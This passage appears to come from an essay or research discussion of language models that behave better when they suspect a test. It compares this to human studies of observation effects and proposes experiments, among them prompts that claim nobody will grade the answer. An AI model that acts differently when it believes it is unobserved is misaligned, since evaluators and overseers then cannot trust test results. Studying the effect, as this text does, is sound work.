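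The comparison with pictures of eyes is only partly apt, because a model that suspects it is being tested is judging whether somebody is really observing it, and it is often right. It is more like the dictators in Hoffman's experiment, most of whom kept everything once an envelope hid their choice from the researcher. A closer equivalent of the eyes would be a prompt that combines typical test wording with a credible statement that nobody will read or grade the answer.

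The models may have had reasons for this behavior other than trying to earn good grades. They may have learned from human writing that people behave better when somebody is watching, or from articles about AI testing that a tempting loophole is usually a trap. A model might also infer that a fictional situation has an expected answer and give it. Repeating the experiment with a base model and with later versions of the same model would help explain the result, as it did in the games.

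Experiments on cooperation are also harder to interpret when a model suspects a test. A prisoner's dilemma with neatly stated payoffs looks like an experiment, and a model that recognises it has good reason to think someone will study its answer. Its moves may then be a poor guide to how it treats other agents in ordinary work. The experiment at bus stops in Las Vegas showed the same problem with people in the dictator game.
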